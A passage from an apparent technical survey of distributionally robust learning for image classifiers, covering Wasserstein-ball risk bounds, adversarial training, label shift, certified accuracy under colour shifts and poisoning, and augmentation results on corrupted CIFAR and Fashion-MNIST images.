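Their own method, like that of Bennouna and colleagues, adds a second ball to account for sampling error. After moving the images, the attacker may reweight them, within a limit γ on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the weights change. This reduced the loss due to overfitting from 7.8 points to 3.4. On CIFAR-10 with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, the loss fell from 6.8 to 2.6, but on CIFAR-100 it fell only from 7.5 to 5.9. A higher γ reduced overfitting further, but γ = 0.2 lowered accuracy on clean images to 80.4%.

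Stopping early works better than training with any of these methods to the end. Standard adversarial training, stopped at its best point, has 52.9% accuracy under attack, 4.3 points more than the new method has at the end of training. This comparison slightly favors early stopping, because the best point was chosen using the test images.

The method comes with a theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain the results. Like the bound of Bennouna and colleagues, it can fail, here with probability at most

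e^(−γn) (4/δ)^m,

where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover all possible inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that m is manageable because images have few intrinsic dimensions. But for a 26-dimensional cube and a budget of 8/255, m is about 10^39, and with 50,000 images γ would have to be around 10^35. They used 0.1.

### Any deployment distribution within the radius

By definition, the worst-case risk over a ball around D bounds the natural risk on every D′ in it. Azizian and colleagues prove a version for a ball around the sample. If sampling takes up a radius of ε_n, the worst-case risk at radius ε bounds the risk on every D′ with

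W_2(D, D′) ≤ √( ε(ε − ε_n) ).

With ε = 0.1 and ε_n = 0.02, this leaves 0.089 for the shift, slightly more than the 0.08 one would get by subtracting.

A high risk on D′ doesn't necessarily mean that the shift has fooled the classifier, since the new data may be hard for everyone. The excess risk corrects for this by subtracting the lowest risk that any function in a comparison class can reach on D′. For regression with neural networks, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, prove that for every D′ within ε of D,

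excess risk on D′ ≤ excess worst-case risk around D + 4εL,

where L is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the prediction error.

When no function in the comparison class is steeper than 1, the 4 is the product of two factors of 2. Let g be the best function in the class for D′. The learner's risk on D′ is at most its worst-case risk, which exceeds g's worst-case risk by at most the excess. Every distribution in the ball lies within 2ε of D′, again by the triangle inequality, and g's loss changes by at most 2L per unit of distance because inputs and responses can both move. So g's worst-case risk is at most g's risk on D′ plus 2ε × 2L = 4Lε.

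Their error rate for a trained network is less encouraging. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected excess risk on D′ is of order

n^(−a/(2d+3a)) + ε n^((d+1)/(2d+3a)),

where a is the smoothness of the true function. The second term grows with the sample size. This happens because the theorem lets the network become steeper as n increases, so that it can approximate the true function better, and a steep network is sensitive to shifts. With ten input dimensions, a = 2 and a million examples, the first term is 0.35 and the second is 345ε. The shift has to be smaller than 0.001 to keep the second term below the first. The learner could cap the steepness instead, but then some approximation error would remain however much data there was.

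### What a larger radius buys

A larger radius covers more shifts, but it can also make the learner too cautious. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, complain that earlier bounds only get worse as the radius grows, so they can't show what one gains from it. For order 1 and a loss with Lipschitz constant L, they bound the excess risk on D′ after ordinary training by

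L × W_1(D, D′) + (lowest risk on D − lowest risk on D′) + sampling error.

Robust training with radius ε replaces W_1(D, D′) in the bound with the distance from D′ to the ball around D, which is ε shorter, or zero if the ball contains D′. But it also adds a penalty equal to the most that the risk of the best decision for D can rise within the ball.

The penalty can cancel the whole gain. In one of their examples, the data are a single number z, which always equals 1 in training. The learner chooses x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. Ordinary training picks x = 1. If z rises to 1 + s in deployment, the loss is s. A smaller x would have reduced the loss to 0, so the excess risk is also s. Robust training with any radius below 1 also picks x = 1 and has the same loss. Its bound is no better either, because the shorter distance lowers the bound by ε and the penalty adds ε back. Robust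 training improves the bound only if the best decision for D is less sensitive to shifts than the most sensitive decision allowed.

Li and colleagues conclude that this kind of robust training is the better choice when the learner knows how large the shift is but not its direction. When the learner knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, a rival method called robust satisficing can do better. It limits how fast the loss may grow with distance instead of fixing a radius.

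### How far apart are two real datasets?

To choose a radius for the shift, one has to estimate W_p(D, D′). Given one sample from each distribution, software can find the closest matching between them, but the resulting distance includes sampling error from both. In the cube example, two samples of 50,000 images from the same population would be at least 0.49 apart, so a large measured distance would not by itself indicate a shift.

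Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Raising all of them by 0.2 leaves a 3 readable but moves the image by 5.6 in Euclidean distance. Drawing 20 white pixels to close the gaps in the 3 turns it into an 8 and moves the image by only 4.5. A separate limit on each image that allows the brighter 3 therefore also allows the 8. The 8 keeps the label "3", so a classifier that correctly reads it as an 8 is counted as wrong.

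Correct labels can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, if a hospital lowers the threshold at which its doctors call a scan abnormal, some scans will have different correct labels. A Wasserstein ball that only allows inputs to move doesn't usefully cover this kind of shift.

### When some labels become more common

Label frequencies may change even if every label keeps its meaning. If 10% of patients in the training data are ill and 30% in deployment, the label-preserving distance between the two distributions is infinite, so no ball of finite radius around the training distribution contains the deployment distribution.

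The simplest fix is to bound each class separately. Suppose the inputs of each class shift by at most ε, and the worst-case error rates within that radius are 5% for healthy patients and 40% for ill ones. If 10% of patients are ill, the overall bound is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. If 30% are ill, it is 15.5%. If the new class frequencies are unknown, the lowest bound guaranteed to hold is 40%.

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball also covers this shift, because 20% of the patients have in effect changed class. Its bound is the adversarial risk of the original data plus 20 points, or 28.5% if the limit ε applies to each input. The separate bounds are lower here because they use the new frequencies.

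### Certified accuracy when colours change

One way to avoid the problem with pixel distances is to measure distance by the transformation that caused the change. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022). For colour shifts, they multiply the red, green and blue values by powers of two and rescale the image. The distance between two images is the size of the exponents that turn one into the other, or infinite if no exponents do.

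Their classifier applies a random transformation to each input before classifying it. Suppose a transport plan moves an image by t. The random versions of the old and the new image overlap, and the chance of a correct answer can differ between the two by at most the share that doesn't overlap. If a concave function ψ(t) bounds that share, then Jensen's inequality gives, for order 1,

accuracy on D′ ≥ accuracy on D − ψ(ε).

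For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 σ) ), where erf is the error function. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, accuracy can drop by at most 19.7 percentage points. The bound works for any network and doesn't require its Lipschitz constant, because the noise limits how fast the accuracy can change. Computing the bound takes about 25 seconds.

The best certificates don't depend on the radius. For hue, which can be pictured as an angle on a colour wheel, the classifier rotates the hue of each image by a random angle. An image and its rotated copy then have the same random versions, so ψ is 0 and the certified accuracy is 87.9% for every hue shift. For colour shifts, the classifier keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it, which gives a certified accuracy of 87.1%.

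These are strong guarantees against narrow shifts. The classifier gets them by discarding the information that the shift could change, which only works if the transformation is known beforehand. A real change of lighting also moves shadows, which makes the distance infinite. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that distances fixed in advance may not suit more complicated changes, such as those in weather patterns, user preferences or facial expressions.

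Kumar and colleagues also applied the theorem to poisoned training data, with Euclidean distance between images. The learner trains on part of the poisoned data, measures the randomised classifier's accuracy on the rest, and subtracts ψ(ε) to get a lower bound on clean accuracy. With σ = 0.4 and a poison of size 0.1, ψ(ε) is about 10 percentage points. Unlike Theorem 1 applied to a training sample, this gives a guarantee for new images. It requires the attacker to poison each image independently, so that the held-out images are a fair sample. The attack normally optimises all the perturbations together, so they changed it to meet this requirement. In their experiments, accuracy on poisoned and clean images was similar even for large poisons, but the added noise reduced both substantially.

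### Blurred and noisy photographs

For broader shifts, the evidence comes from tests that give no certified bound on risk. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain the usual test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. In *DRO-Augment Framework*, Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis (2025) trained networks on clean images and altered copies of them, a method called data augmentation. They also penalized the slope of the loss to approximate the worst-case risk over a small Wasserstein ball.

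The table shows some of their results as percentage accuracy, first without the penalty and then with it. The "consistency loss" rewards a network for giving the same answer to different copies of an image. The attacks are on Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 8/255.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-100-C | Fashion-MNIST under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9 / 49.2 | 9.4 / 13.2 |
| Altered copies | 61.3 / 62.9 | 30.5 / 35.4 |
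| Altered copies and consistency loss | 63.9 / 65.1 | 36.3 / 44.6 |
| The same, plus mixtures of images | 67.1 / 67.6 | 17.9 / 21.8 |

The penalty helps in every row, but on corrupted images it adds at most 1.6 points overall, while altered copies alone add 13.4. The penalty's gains are larger for seven kinds of noise and blur, typically 2 to 5 points. Many of the other corruptions change an image in a more organised way, and the altered copies probably resemble them more than the small changes the penalty guards against do.

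Hu and colleagues didn't measure the Wasserstein distance between the corrupted and clean images, so their experiments test the training method but not the bound. Robustness to one kind of shift also doesn't guarantee robustness to another. The training recipe in the last row has the highest accuracy on corrupted images, but its accuracy under attack is less than half that of the recipe above it.
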